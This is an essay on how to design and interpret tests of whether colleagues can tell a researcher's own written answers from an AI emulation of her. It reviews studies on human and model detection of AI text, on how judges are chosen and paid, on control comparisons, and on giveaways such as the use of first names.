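Suppose the researcher who studies monitors explains why she would test one on 12 real mistakes, while the emulation chooses the 500 invented ones. A colleague of six years picks her answer because she has complained to him about invented data since they met. A specialist who doesn't know her picks it because the other answer misuses a statistical term. A freelance editor who spends his days repairing ChatGPT drafts hasn't followed either argument, but he picks her answer because the other one sounds to him like a chatbot. All three judges are correct, but only the colleague recognized something about the researcher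 herself.

The colleague may be unable to do what the editor did. After six years of meetings, he knows what the researcher thinks and how she talks, but he may not know how language models write. An emulation trained on her papers will also repeat many of the opinions and phrases he associates with her. The editor has no such associations and can judge only by the prose, which won't help if the emulation writes well or the researcher writes rather like a chatbot.

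### What knowing the person adds

The clearest evidence that acquaintance matters comes from *Individual Turing Test*. A volunteer gave researchers about ten years of private messages, more than 72,000 in all. The researchers used them to make five imitations of the volunteer with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They fine-tuned one on the messages, gave two others different ways of looking up old messages, and combined fine-tuning with each look-up method in the last two.

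The volunteer and all five versions answered 60 prompts. Half were small talk, such as what news the person had seen recently, and half asked about lasting opinions and preferences. Judges saw the six replies in shuffled order and ranked them by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and none was an immediate relative. The other five were strangers who received a basic profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

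The friends significantly preferred the genuine replies even to the best imitation, which combined fine-tuning with an organised memory of past messages. The strangers' favourite was an imitation with the memory but no fine-tuning. They significantly preferred it to the genuine replies, while the friends thought it one of the least convincing. When a prompt asked about big cities and small ones, for example, the volunteer chose big cities in two short sentences. The memory-only version's reply also leaned towards big cities but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. That reply ranked last on average for the prompt.

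With one volunteer and 12 judges, some of the difference could be due to the particular people involved. The significance tests also treat every comparison as independent, although the same few people made them all. A larger model might have fooled more of the friends. The questions were also about everyday life, which friends share. The experiment is a good reason to recruit people who know the target, but it doesn't show how much better than strangers they would do on technical questions.

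Closeness may also be a poor basis for choosing judges. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people held three-minute text chats with someone they knew or with a model imitating that person. There were 12 targets. The best model passed as the real person in 44% of its chats, but the real people passed in only 71% of theirs, so judges often mistook people they knew for machines. Of the judges' characteristics, only how often they texted the target and how much experience they had with AI significantly predicted accuracy. Even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted the person.

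Most of these judges were computer science students in their early twenties, and the result is only a correlation. Still, it makes sense that people recognise someone best in the medium they usually communicate in. For written technical answers, the best judge may be a collaborator in another country who has read hundreds of the researcher's comments on drafts, rather than an officemate who mostly talks to her.

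### Field experts often miss machine writing

Knowing a subject doesn't seem to help much with recognising AI text about it. In one study covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers read academic excerpts and correctly identified 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In two others, eight spine surgeons could not tell who had written applicants' personal statements, and eight experienced peer reviewers had difficulty with abstracts on shoulder and elbow surgery. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a finding that peer reviewers in human-computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance when guessing who wrote abstracts.

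Some of these panels were tiny, and none of the judges was looking for a particular author. Abstracts and personal statements also follow strict conventions, which probably makes them easy to imitate. A paragraph of reasoning about a new problem gives a specialist more chances to find a mistake. But a mistake helps identify the emulation only if the researcher would not have made it herself, and a specialist who doesn't know her can only assume that she wouldn't.

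### Experienced AI users as detectors

Some people are very good at recognising machine writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read nonfiction articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Four who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, felt confident but did little better than guessing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about half of the human ones. Five others, who regularly used AI for writing and editing, judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. They received no training or feedback, and they stayed accurate when the experimenters had a model paraphrase its text or told it how to avoid sounding like AI.

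The paper's title overstates the role of frequent use, because the experimenters also selected the judges by testing them. After one person did extremely well in a pilot, they recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds and gave them five difficult articles. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to read the rest of the pilot's 60 articles. Four of those five reached the pass mark of 54 correct, so six of the ten people with the right kind of experience did not qualify. The high scores on the first 60 articles partly reflect this selection, but the other 240 articles were new to everyone.

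A judge who passes can still fail later, as one of the five did after scoring exactly 54. When the experimenters switched to o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, this judge caught only 17% of its articles, and then none of those written to evade detection. The judge had treated informal language as a sign of a human author, and the new model wrote informally. The other four judges did well enough to keep the majority vote accurate, which is a good reason not to rely on one expert. The experiment didn't include scientific papers, so we don't know how these judges would do on technical answers.

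Other studies suggest that frequent AI use is not enough to make someone a skilled detector. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) found no relation between accuracy and how often 254 Czech speakers worked with AI. They asked about general use, and someone can ask a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas every day without learning much about its prose. In *TURING*, by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), 214 participants averaged around 59% on texts in ten genres. If an emulation test needs skilled detectors, its organizers should screen candidates on other material first instead of accepting anyone who says they use ChatGPT daily.

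Hanania's survey of his readers informally illustrates the same problem. Being a regular reader didn't help, but on the Maine article, people who had felt most confident beforehand were right 81% of the time, compared with 48% for those with no confidence. Knowing his opinions may have misled some respondents. Claude's version of the housing article mentioned Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, which was plausible because Hanania had written about him. Of the 32 people who mentioned Bukele or El Salvador in explaining their choice, 22 were wrong.

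One forum commenter who read the articles found the right answers "utterly obvious". They thought the AI versions had the slick voice of current chatbots, while Hanania's own style was plain and matter-of-fact. In their view, people who guessed wrong had outdated ideas about what a model would write. One respondent fits this description. They decided that a joke about Bernie Sanders was too politically incorrect and funny for an AI, but Claude had written it. However, the commenter was replying to published results, so we can't tell how well they would have done in a blind test. Hanania's respondents were also self-selected, and about 90% were men.

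### A model as an extra judge

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer have since helped to test AI models as detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave each model a single text and a simple prompt, with no web access or list of possible authors. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate of 72 models on a sample of 860 documents, correctly identified who had written the prose 94% of the time. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did so 55% of the time.

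The best models can also identify who wrote a text. Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public. It also named at least one author for 46% of research preprints posted after its training data ended. This works only for people whose writing was in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 named fewer than 2% of authors it had described as completely unfamiliar.

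A model might therefore combine the editor's skill with some of the colleague's, at least for a researcher who has published a lot. It could judge every pair cheaply, and its results would show how much a well-read outsider can detect. But recognising her writing is easier than telling it from a deliberate imitation. The commenter on Hanania's survey reported that, in a quick test, Claude seemed to attribute its own imitations to Hanania. Epoch AI found that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, missed about 10% of AI passages that imitated a named author's style. The experimenters should use a model from a different developer than the emulation's base model, and give it the same forced choice as the human judges.

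A model's verdicts can't replace those of colleagues, because its information about the researcher comes mostly from public writing, which the emulation also draws on. A colleague may know that she changed her mind last spring and hasn't published anything about it. The judges also must not consult a model. If several of them paste the answers into the same detector, their verdicts will look independent even though they all come from one program.

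### Few colleagues, and many reasons to exclude them

A researcher may have fewer suitable judges than co-authors. Suppose she has 25 co-authors. Ten worked with her on a single large paper and hardly know her, five have moved to other fields, and four helped to build the emulation. That leaves six possible judges, some of whom will be too busy to take part.

The researcher could nominate the judges, as Dennett and Strasser did for the Dennett experiment. She knows who understands her work, but she may choose friends who share her views or leave out a former collaborator who knows her habits too well. The emulation's developers have a more obvious interest in the result. If they chose the judges, they could pick people who have met her only twice at conferences and describe them as colleagues when reporting that the judges couldn't spot the emulation.

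The experimenters should write entry criteria before they have any names. They might require two joint papers with the researcher in the past five years, or regular comments on her unpublished drafts over the same period. Someone outside the project can apply the criteria to publication records and group membership lists, and invite everyone who qualifies. The researcher can suggest people the records miss, as long as they meet the same criteria. The experimenters should report how many people declined or dropped out, since colleagues who doubt they would recognise her answers may be the least willing to take part.

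Colleagues may also have discussed a test question with her, especially one of the newest, because unpublished results tend to come from people she knows. Someone who has already heard her opinion can pick out her answer from memory. Judges should read each question and report any such conversation before seeing the answers, so that the experimenters can drop the verdict on that question and keep the judge's others. A colleague who supplied a result for one of the questions should not judge that question at all.

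Judges may care about the outcome too. Some will want the emulation to succeed because they would like to use it or have invested in the company that makes it. Others will want it to fail because they dislike the idea of replacing a friend with a program, or worry that they will be replaced next. A judge who wants it to fail will probably read more carefully, which does no harm unless they cheat by asking the researcher or using a detector. A judge who wants it to succeed can help it simply by not trying. Their accuracy will drift towards 50%, and nobody can distinguish that from an honest inability to tell the answers apart.

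No one who built the emulation or has money in it should be a judge. Excluding everyone with an opinion would leave very few people, so the experimenters can ask the remaining judges beforehand which result they hope for, then check whether those who want the emulation to pass are worse at telling its answers from the researcher's.

### Preparing and paying the judges

Before the test, every judge should fill in a questionnaire about their relationship with the researcher and their experience with AI. Shi and colleagues used seven-point scales for closeness, frequency of texting and familiarity with AI assistants, and checked the first two with the target. A version for colleagues could ask:

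- how many projects they have worked on with her, and when the last one ended
- how often they read her informal writing, such as emails and comments on drafts
- whether they regularly edit text that an AI has written, as opposed to using AI for other work
- which result they hope for, and whether they would gain from it

The question about dates matters because someone who worked with her closely until 2019 may be an expert on opinions she no longer holds.

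Payment should depend partly on accuracy. If judges receive $10 for each correct verdict on 20 pairs, someone who guesses can expect $100 and someone who is right 80% of the time can expect $160. The extra $60 may not mean much to a well-paid researcher, who might care more about a donation to a charity they choose. Russell and colleagues paid a flat $2 per article but required a written explanation of each decision, which made it hard to finish without reading the article. An emulation test can both pay for accuracy and require explanations. The experimenters should pay the accuracy bonus only after all the judges have finished, since an early payment would reveal how many verdicts were right.

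Practice helps if judges learn whether they were right. In an experiment by Milička and colleagues, each person read 20 pairs of short texts, one human and one by GPT-4o. Those who got feedback after every pair were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for those who got it only at the end, and their advantage became consistent in the second half. Without immediate feedback, people who felt completely certain scored below chance. But Shi and colleagues told judges the right answer after every chat and found no significant improvement over successive rounds, perhaps because the judges met a different system each time.

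Around 20 practice pairs with feedback therefore seem reasonable, using old questions that do not appear in the test. Choosing the source of the machine answers is harder. If they come from the emulation itself, judges will learn its habits, and the test will show whether colleagues can spot it once they are used to it, which is useful to know if they would consult it every week. If the answers come from another model imitating the researcher, the result applies better to colleagues who are meeting the emulation for the first time. The experimenters should decide which situation they want to test and state it in the report. In either case, feedback should stop when the real trials begin.

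The experimenters also need rules for excluding careless judges. Milička and colleagues included three pairs followed by a simple question about the topic, such as whether the texts were about a desert or a library. They excluded 33 of their 291 participants for getting at least one of these questions wrong. An emulation test could ask which of two experiments an answer proposed. The rules must not depend on accuracy in the real trials, because removing low scorers would make the emulation look easier to detect and removing high scorers would make it look harder. If only a few colleagues take part, the experimenters should also report the result with no one excluded.

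### Separate results for each kind of judge

Close colleagues should be the main judges, since the test is about whether they can recognise the researcher's answers. The other groups help explain how the colleagues did it.

| Judge | Knows the researcher | Knows the field | Recognises AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close colleague | Yes | Yes | Varies |
| Specialist who doesn't know her | Only from publications, if at all | Yes | Varies |
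| Editor who has passed a detection test | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Frontier AI model | From public writing | To a large extent | Yes |

If colleagues are right 80% of the time, while specialists and editors are right 55% of the time, the colleagues have probably noticed something personal that the emulation lacks. If the editors also score 80%, the emulation's prose is enough to identify it, and the colleagues may have noticed nothing more. The colleagues' written reasons would help to show whether they had, as would a second run after the builders had improved the prose. Averaging all the judges' scores together would hide the difference between the groups, just as a single average would hide the difference between grades of question.

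The experimenters should also divide the colleagues by whether they regularly edit AI text. If only those who do can find the genuine answers, years of working with her have not been enough on their own. With six or eight colleagues this comparison will be very rough, so the experimenters should publish each judge's score next to their questionnaire answers rather than group averages. In such a small group, other colleagues might work out who scored what, so each judge should agree to publication before starting.

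## What should the emulation be compared with besides the researcher?

Suppose colleagues correctly identify the researcher's answer over the emulation's 60% of the time. The emulation may have captured how she thinks, or the colleagues may have hurried. They might also do no better if the other answers were imitations by a former student, or came from a rival laboratory that wasn't imitating her. Detection accuracy alone can't separate these explanations, so the same judges need to compare her answers with those of other people and other models.

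### Five comparisons

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| A human impersonator | Anyone who knows her well could fool the colleagues as often |
| The same base model without her personal data | The general model did the work and her data added nothing |
| Another expert answering as themselves | Her answers are what any specialist would say |
| A deliberately poor imitation | The judges weren't trying, or knew too little to notice |
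| Her own second answer, weeks later | She disagrees with herself as often as the emulation disagrees with her |

The human impersonator could be one of the researcher's former doctoral students who now works elsewhere. He gets the same questions, documents and length limit as the emulation, and tries to write what she would write. If colleagues mistake his answers for hers in 40% of pairs and the emulation's in 35%, the emulation is roughly as convincing as someone who spent years in her group. If he fools them only 10% of the time, the emulation has done something that is hard even for someone who has known her for years. An impersonator who made little effort would make the emulation look better than it is, so the experimenters should recruit two or three, pay them for every judge they fool, and report each one's score.

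Comparing the emulation with its base model shows how much of the emulation's success comes from the researcher's data. The base model should answer under the same instructions, but without her papers and notes or any further training on them. This is harder to arrange if she publishes a lot, because the base model was probably trained on her papers and may reproduce her opinions when given only her name. The experimenters can run it twice, once with her name and once with only a description of her field. If the version with just her name does as well as the full emulation, the builders' work on her private notes made no difference that the judges could detect.

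Removing one component at a time is useful for the same reason. In the chat experiment by Shi and colleagues, the best model could look up summaries of the person's old messages and passed as that person in 44% of chats. The same fine-tuned model without the summaries passed in 42%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Pairs with another expert set the researcher's answer beside the honest opinion of, say, a specialist in monitoring at another university, written without imitation or AI. If colleagues can't tell the two apart, the questions don't bring out anything distinctive about the researcher, and an emulation that passes on them may only be good at sounding like a specialist. If colleagues are right 85% of the time with these pairs but 55% with the emulation, the emulation has probably picked up something personal. These pairs also show how well colleagues recognise her when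 they can't rely on spotting machine prose.

The poor imitation tests whether the judges would notice a failure. When Colby gave psychiatrists a version of PARRY that replied at random, they did not notice. The imitation's flaws have to be ones that only someone who knows the researcher would catch, since anybody can reject gibberish. The builders could use the same base model to emulate a different researcher with opposing views, and enter its answers in the test as if they were attempts to imitate the original researcher.

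Some answers in the Dennett experiment served this purpose by accident. Nine of the model's 40 answers received no votes from the 25 experts, who gave them an average rating of 1.68 out of 5. One of these answers described consciousness as "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the experts rated it 1.20 for resemblance to Dennett, while the Prolific participants rated it 3.59 for resemblance to a real human philosopher. The experts were therefore paying attention and knew enough to reject an answer that the Prolific participants found plausible, which makes their mistakes on other answers more informative.

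### Mixing the comparisons in one test

A judge who sees the researcher's answer to a question twice will recognise it the second time, so each judge should see each question only once. With one version of the base model, there are five kinds of rival answer to compare with the researcher's, including the emulation's. With 40 questions, each judge would see eight pairs of each kind in random order. The next judge would see the same questions with the rivals rotated, so that each question is paired with a different kind of rival.

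The instructions should state that the other answer may come from a person or a machine. A judge who always expects a machine will look for the wrong things when a person wrote it.

Eight emulation pairs per judge is not many, and a small group may not be able to run every comparison. I would keep both the other expert and the poor imitation, because without them a result near 50% has too many possible explanations.

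### The Personal Imitation Game

Wellyanto and colleagues studied human impersonators with their Personal Imitation Game, in which three people who know one another share a text chat. The target chats normally, the impersonator pretends to be the target, and the interrogator has up to ten minutes to decide which is which. The interrogator and the target split a $10 prize if the interrogator is right; otherwise the impersonator gets all of it.

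Ten groups of three students first played without any AI, rotating roles over three rounds each. The interrogators found the target in 17 of the 30 rounds. They nearly always used the full ten minutes, and a round averaged 64 messages, so they had a fair amount of text to judge from. Knowing one another well may have helped both sides, since the interrogators were wrong every time in the closest group and right every time in the two next closest.

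The AI system then imitated the paper's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. Before each reply, it searched an archive of about 434,000 messages from his conversations and added the 50 most relevant excerpts to the prompt. The prompt also contained his scores on a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography.

Twenty of his friends took part in pairs, and nobody told them beforehand that an AI was involved. In the first round, the system played the author while one friend impersonated him and the other judged. The second round was an ordinary game between people, to keep up the pretence. In the third, each friend chatted separately with the real author and the system, believing the other friend was in the game too.

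| Interrogator chose between | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A person and a human impersonator | Person chosen in 17 of 30 rounds | 39% to 73% |
| The AI and a friend, both as the author | AI chosen in 7 of 10 rounds | 40% to 89% |
| The author and the AI | Author chosen in 13 of 20 rounds | 43% to 82% |

None of these results differs significantly from chance, and with so few rounds only a large difference would have been significant. Still, if friends can barely recognise each other in the human-only games, an AI that fools them in the same format may not be doing anything remarkable.

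The paper distinguishes three claims about such a system: that it beats a human impersonator, that it beats the author it imitates, and that judges can't distinguish it from him. A system could easily beat a bad impersonator and still lose to the author nine times out of ten. If judges couldn't distinguish the system from the author, they would choose it about half the time. If they chose it 80% of the time, it would have beaten him, but they would clearly be noticing a difference and mistaking it for a sign of authenticity. An exaggerated copy could win this way, although several of the friends found the system's exaggerated style suspicious.

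The apparent ranking, with the author first, the AI second and his friends third, may partly reflect the test's design. The AI always faced a friend in the first round and the author in the third. By the third round, both friends had read the AI's messages, and half of the friends had spent a round impersonating the author. The author also had to keep up two chats at once, while a separate copy of the AI handled each. A test with written answers avoids most of these problems because the experimenters can shuffle the order of the comparisons.

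The experiment also didn't test the AI without the personal archive, so we can't tell whether those ten years of messages improved the imitation. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that prompting alone might account for much of what they saw.

### The researcher's second answer

If the researcher answers the same question again two months later, she may recommend something different. The self-consistency ceiling is how closely her second answers match her first, and it limits how faithful an emulation can be shown to be. If her two sets of answers agree on 80% of questions, an emulation that matches her first answers on 75% is doing very well.

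The forced choice doesn't work for comparing the researcher's first answer with her second, because both are hers. Instead, someone who knows the field but not where the answers came from can read her first answer beside another one and say whether the two recommend the same thing. The other answer is sometimes her second, sometimes the emulation's and sometimes another expert's.

She should write her second set of answers without rereading the first and before seeing the emulation's. A gap of one or two months seems sensible, because after three days she will mostly remember what she wrote, and after a year she may have learned something that changed her mind. She can note any question on which she knows her opinion has changed.

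An emulation can score above the ceiling. Suppose that, on any given day, the researcher has an 80% chance of recommending experiment A and a 20% chance of recommending experiment B. Two of her answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², so the ceiling is 68%. An emulation that always recommends A will match her 80% of the time, because it always gives the answer she gives most often.

The robot question in the Dennett experiment shows what can happen without a second answer. Only five of the 25 experts recognised Dennett's denial that smart machines have beliefs, while eleven chose a model answer closer to his earlier writing and eight chose another, about chess computers. Of the 47 Prolific participants who saw this question, 18 picked Dennett's answer, a higher proportion than among the experts. The numbers are small, but knowing Dennett's work may have made the experts less likely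 to recognise his answer.

Dennett later wished he had said more about chess computers, and he called them very limited agents. If he had answered the question again then, his answer might have contradicted the model's less than his first one did. A grader with only the first answer would have marked the model wrong.

*DigiDan's "Mistake"* suggests that a digital replica is a snapshot, or an average, of what someone has said over the years. An average may look more typical of the person than anything they say today. Colleagues who want the researcher's current advice need the emulation to match what she thinks now, so the experimenters should treat her recent answers as the standard even when they contradict her old papers.

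### What larger studies of simulated individuals found

Studies of survey answers have used the same idea with many more people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had a language model predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants took the survey again two weeks later, and the team divided the model's accuracy by how accurately the participants reproduced their own answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) say in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that the original 2024 version of the paper reported a ratio of 85%.

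Even a prediction that ignores the individual can get a high ratio, so that figure doesn't show that the model is close to a perfect copy. Park and colleagues have since rewritten the paper using Claude Opus 5.5. In the new version, people repeated 79.5% of their answers when retested, and the model matched 72.8% when it had both the interview and other survey responses, a ratio of about 92%. But giving everyone the most common answer to each question would match 59.3%, which is already 75% of people's own consistency. The model closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the retest score.

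Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, included the comparison that the Personal Imitation Game lacked. They ran 19 new studies on people who had previously answered more than 500 questions, and gave a model each person's earlier answers so that it could act as their "digital twin". The new questions included whether the person would share a particular news article. A twin's accuracy was one minus its average error as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, answering 6 when the person answered 5 would score 0.833.

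The personal data helped the twins, but not much. They averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for the same model with 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for the model with no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers. The team also checked whether people who scored higher than others on an outcome had twins that did the same. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation was 0.20 for the twins, 0.15 for the demographic version, and 0.08 for the model with no personal information.

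Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern with several other models. Overall accuracy on 17 tasks was 68% to 72%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and random answers could have produced the correlations on about half the tasks.

In four public datasets, Ahn and colleagues compared each model with a baseline that predicts the average of other people's answers to the question. The baseline was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In one dataset it reached 92.6% of people's retest accuracy, while the model, which had been given hundreds of each person's answers, reached 89.0%.

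They then subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving only each person's difference from that average. In the dataset with repeated answers, 61% of the variation in these differences was stable over about four weeks, so most of the variation was not random. Nearly all of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz but dislikes cilantro. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this question-specific part, while the model recovered about 10%. Two models did worse at this after fine-tuning.

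When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each person's predictions to somebody else in the same study, the small correlation almost vanished, so the models were using some information about the individual. The models also did much better on questions about support for policies than on the other questions. The paper's results can't show whether the personal data was more relevant to policy or the models used it better. The difference is a reason to doubt that an emulation can learn much about a researcher's opinions on one subject from 200 papers on another.

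The newest results are more encouraging. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only demographic information, its answers agreed more often with a generic simulation (75%) than with the person it was imitating (61%). With the interview and survey responses, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. However, these responses did not improve its predictions of what people would do in economic games for real money. What people say about themselves may not predict some of their choices well, and an emulation built from a researcher's published advice could similarly struggle to predict what she would do with her own experiment.

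These studies used survey questions and games. Technical answers don't have an average in the same sense, so the nearest substitute is other experts' answers. Suppose a grader finds that the researcher's second answers match her first on 80% of questions, the emulation's match on 70%, and another expert's match on 60%. Dividing 70 by 80 gives the emulation a score of 88%, which its builders could advertise as near-perfect fidelity. But the other expert, who wasn't trying to imitate her, scores 75% by the same calculation. The emulation's match rate is halfway between the other expert's and the researcher's own.

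## What can give the answers away apart from their content?

A judge can recognize the researcher's answer by a tell, a feature that reveals an answer's source without bearing on its technical content. Suppose she recommends testing the monitor on the 12 real mistakes and refers to the man who collected them as Tom, while the emulation cites him by surname and year. Her colleague remembers that she and Tom once shared an office, so he picks her answer before he has followed the argument.

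Tells usually raise detection accuracy, but a misleading one can lower it. For example, a judge may assume that a person wrote the answer with a spelling mistake, when an emulation trained on the researcher's emails has reproduced her misspelling.

### Names, dates, wording and length

The clearest giveaway in the Dennett experiment was his use of first names. Two of the questions asked about the work of philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor. Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model used their surnames in every answer but one, which had only pronouns. The experts did better on these two questions than on any others, with 80% and 76% correct.

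Schwitzgebel and colleagues heard about the first-name clue in informal conversations with participants afterwards, so nobody knows how many verdicts depended on it. Without those two questions, the experts' accuracy falls from 51% to 44%, still more than double the chance rate. Knowing that Dennett was on first-name terms with both men is real knowledge of him, but it didn't help experts judge whether the model had his opinion of their work right. An editor can easily change every first name to a surname.

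Dates can also give an answer away, as when an answer from Dennett's model announced a book that had been out for years. An emulation trained on old papers might describe a result as future work when the researcher published it in 2024, and she might mention a workshop she attended last week. The experimenters can put the current date and her publication list in the emulation's prompt, and ask her to leave out recent events that don't matter to her argument. They shouldn't correct the emulation's out-of-date opinions, because judges are supposed to catch those.

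Friends who played the Personal Imitation Game noticed that the AI overdid the author's habits. One complained about the emojis, and another counted "Yo bruh" three times, always in the same format. A third said the AI used "let's gooooo" too early, because the author tends to save it for the end of a conversation. Wellyanto and colleagues had told the AI in its prompt not to repeat messages.

A technical emulation could make a similar mistake by opening every answer with the researcher's favourite caveat. Each answer would seem authentic on its own, but a judge would notice the pattern by the tenth pair. The experimenters should leave the habit in, since it is a real fault of the emulation, but they can show each judge fewer pairs so that judges don't base every verdict on it.

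A plain format gets rid of bullet points and unusual dashes, but length is harder to equalise. With a limit of 250 words, the emulation may write 240 every time, while the researcher stops at 90 when she has nothing to add. Schwitzgebel and colleagues matched the model's answers to the length of Dennett's. On two questions that he had answered at greater length, they needed 16 and 22 attempts to get four usable answers from the model, so a strict length rule can select untypical outputs. Asking both sides for 100 to 200 words would leave some difference in length but reject fewer answers. It would also make the researcher pad an answer she would normally give in two sentences.

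### Speed and gossip

In a live chat, replying too quickly can reveal a machine. Shi and colleagues delayed their models' replies to match the typing speed of the person being imitated, and added random pauses for thought. The system in the Personal Imitation Game took about 25 seconds over nearly every reply. People took a median of 26 seconds but averaged 35, because some replies took much longer. Six of the 20 participants said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, and none of them mentioned its speed. With fixed written answers, the experimenters only have to hide the files' time stamps.

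Judges can also learn outside the experiment who wrote an answer. The researcher might complain over lunch about the question on the 12 mistakes, or a judge who has finished might tell another which answer mentioned Tom. Participants in the Dennett experiment were told not to look anything up or consult friends, but colleagues who share a corridor probably need stronger precautions. Besides asking the researcher to keep quiet, the experimenters can collect all the verdicts within a few days and ask each judge at the end whether they heard anything. A short window will exclude some busy colleagues, which is a real drawback when there are only six or eight.

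### A live answer against a polished one

Some machine answers seem artificial because they are too polished. In chats run by Shi and colleagues, models given only a prompt tended to sound professional and far too enthusiastic. GPT-4o passed as the person it was imitating in only 5% of its chats. Fine-tuned models sounded more natural but were more likely to change the subject abruptly.

Working conditions can also make the answers differ. If the researcher answers in five minutes between meetings, while the emulation drafts, criticises and revises its answer, the judges are comparing a first draft with a revised one.

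Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) made a large unequal comparison of this kind in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*. They took 520 answers by 112 politicians, journalists and other public figures on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel answers audience questions. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the same questions and the opening paragraph of each speaker's Wikipedia article, and told it to reply as that speaker in about 200 words. A representative sample of 948 British adults then rated the answers, believing they all came from the programme.

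People who saw one answer at a time rated the model's answers more authentic than the real ones, and much more coherent and relevant. The team measured each advantage on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every preference favours the model. The authenticity advantage was 0.55 when people saw one answer at a time but only 0.28 when they saw the two side by side. The coherence advantage was above 0.8 in both cases. The raters were making some distinctions, because they found a real answer less authentic when the experimenters attributed it to a randomly chosen public figure.

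The panellists spoke live on national television, while the model produced written text. Herbold acknowledged in 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* that the setting "was a bit unfair". He said his team had expected the model to be more coherent, but the high authenticity ratings surprised him. The panellists also used phrases like "I think" far more often, and the model repeated more words from the question, but these differences didn't seem to affect the ratings.

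Nobody had asked the raters to look for AI-written answers, so the study didn't measure how many would have identified them. Seven participants wrote afterwards that some answers had been so coherent that they wondered about AI. Colleagues who know that one answer is artificial might therefore suspect the smoother one, even though the same polish could make an emulation seem authentic to people who suspect nothing.

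Sounding authentic also didn't mean the model had the speaker's opinions right. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 pairs that raters had judged to differ in content. In 13, the model and the panellist both answered the question but took different positions. In another 14, only the model answered. Dodging a question may be typical of a politician, just as "I don't know, ask Tom" may be typical of a researcher, and an emulation that always has an answer would miss this.

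It makes more sense to copy the conditions under which colleagues would normally get the researcher's advice than to give both sides equal time, because the emulation finishes in seconds. If colleagues would email her and get a considered reply the next day, she should have an hour for each question, a chance to revise, and the same documents as the emulation. With 40 questions, that takes her a full working week.

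### The best of twenty attempts

The number of attempts can matter as much as the time. Suppose one output in ten would fool a particular colleague, and the outputs are independent. A builder who generates 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one that would fool that colleague. A builder who knows the researcher's writing well may be able to pick it out, while the researcher has submitted the only draft she wrote.

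Always taking the emulation's first output is fair and easy to check, but it will sometimes put a broken answer into the test that a real user would discard, such as one that stops mid-sentence. The experimenters can therefore list mechanical grounds for rejection in advance, as Schwitzgebel and colleagues did, and report how many outputs they rejected for each question.

Some users of an emulation will generate several answers and keep the best. The experimenters can test this as a separate condition, in which a typical user chooses from a fixed number of outputs. The result would describe the emulation and its user together, so it shouldn't be advertised as the accuracy of the emulation alone.

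### When the researcher drafts with AI

The researcher's answers may contain machine writing as well. She might paste rough notes into a chatbot and ask for a clear paragraph, as she does with her emails. If both sets of answers sound like a chatbot, detection accuracy could fall towards 50% even if the emulation is poor. If her answers sound more like a chatbot than the emulation's do, judges may confidently mistake the emulation's answers for hers, and accuracy could fall below 50%.

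The experimenters can enforce the ban on AI help by having the researcher write in an editor that records changes, which would show if a whole paragraph appeared at once. But if she has written everything with a chatbot for two years, her colleagues may know her mainly by that prose, and an unaided answer could seem unlike her. I would then let her use her normal tools, except for the emulation and its base model, and say so in the report. The experimenters should also keep her rough notes. If the chatbot supplied an argument that isn't in the notes, that answer is no longer a good sample of her thinking.

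### Training away the machine's habits

Builders can make an emulation sound less like a machine by training it on the researcher's writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how well this works for literary style. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages and a detailed description of the content to write. The team also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

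The human writers earned $75 per passage and could take as long as they liked, so they had better conditions than the panellists on *Question Time*. Each fine-tuned model supplied a single passage.

Readers saw a human imitation and a machine imitation next to a passage by the real author, and chose the imitation that better captured the author's style. The 28 writers were also readers, but never judged their own work. They chose the prompted models' passages about 29% of the time (calculated from the reported odds ratio) and the fine-tuned models' passages 74% of the time. A group of 516 college-educated readers without the writers' training chose the fine-tuned models' passages 80% of the time.

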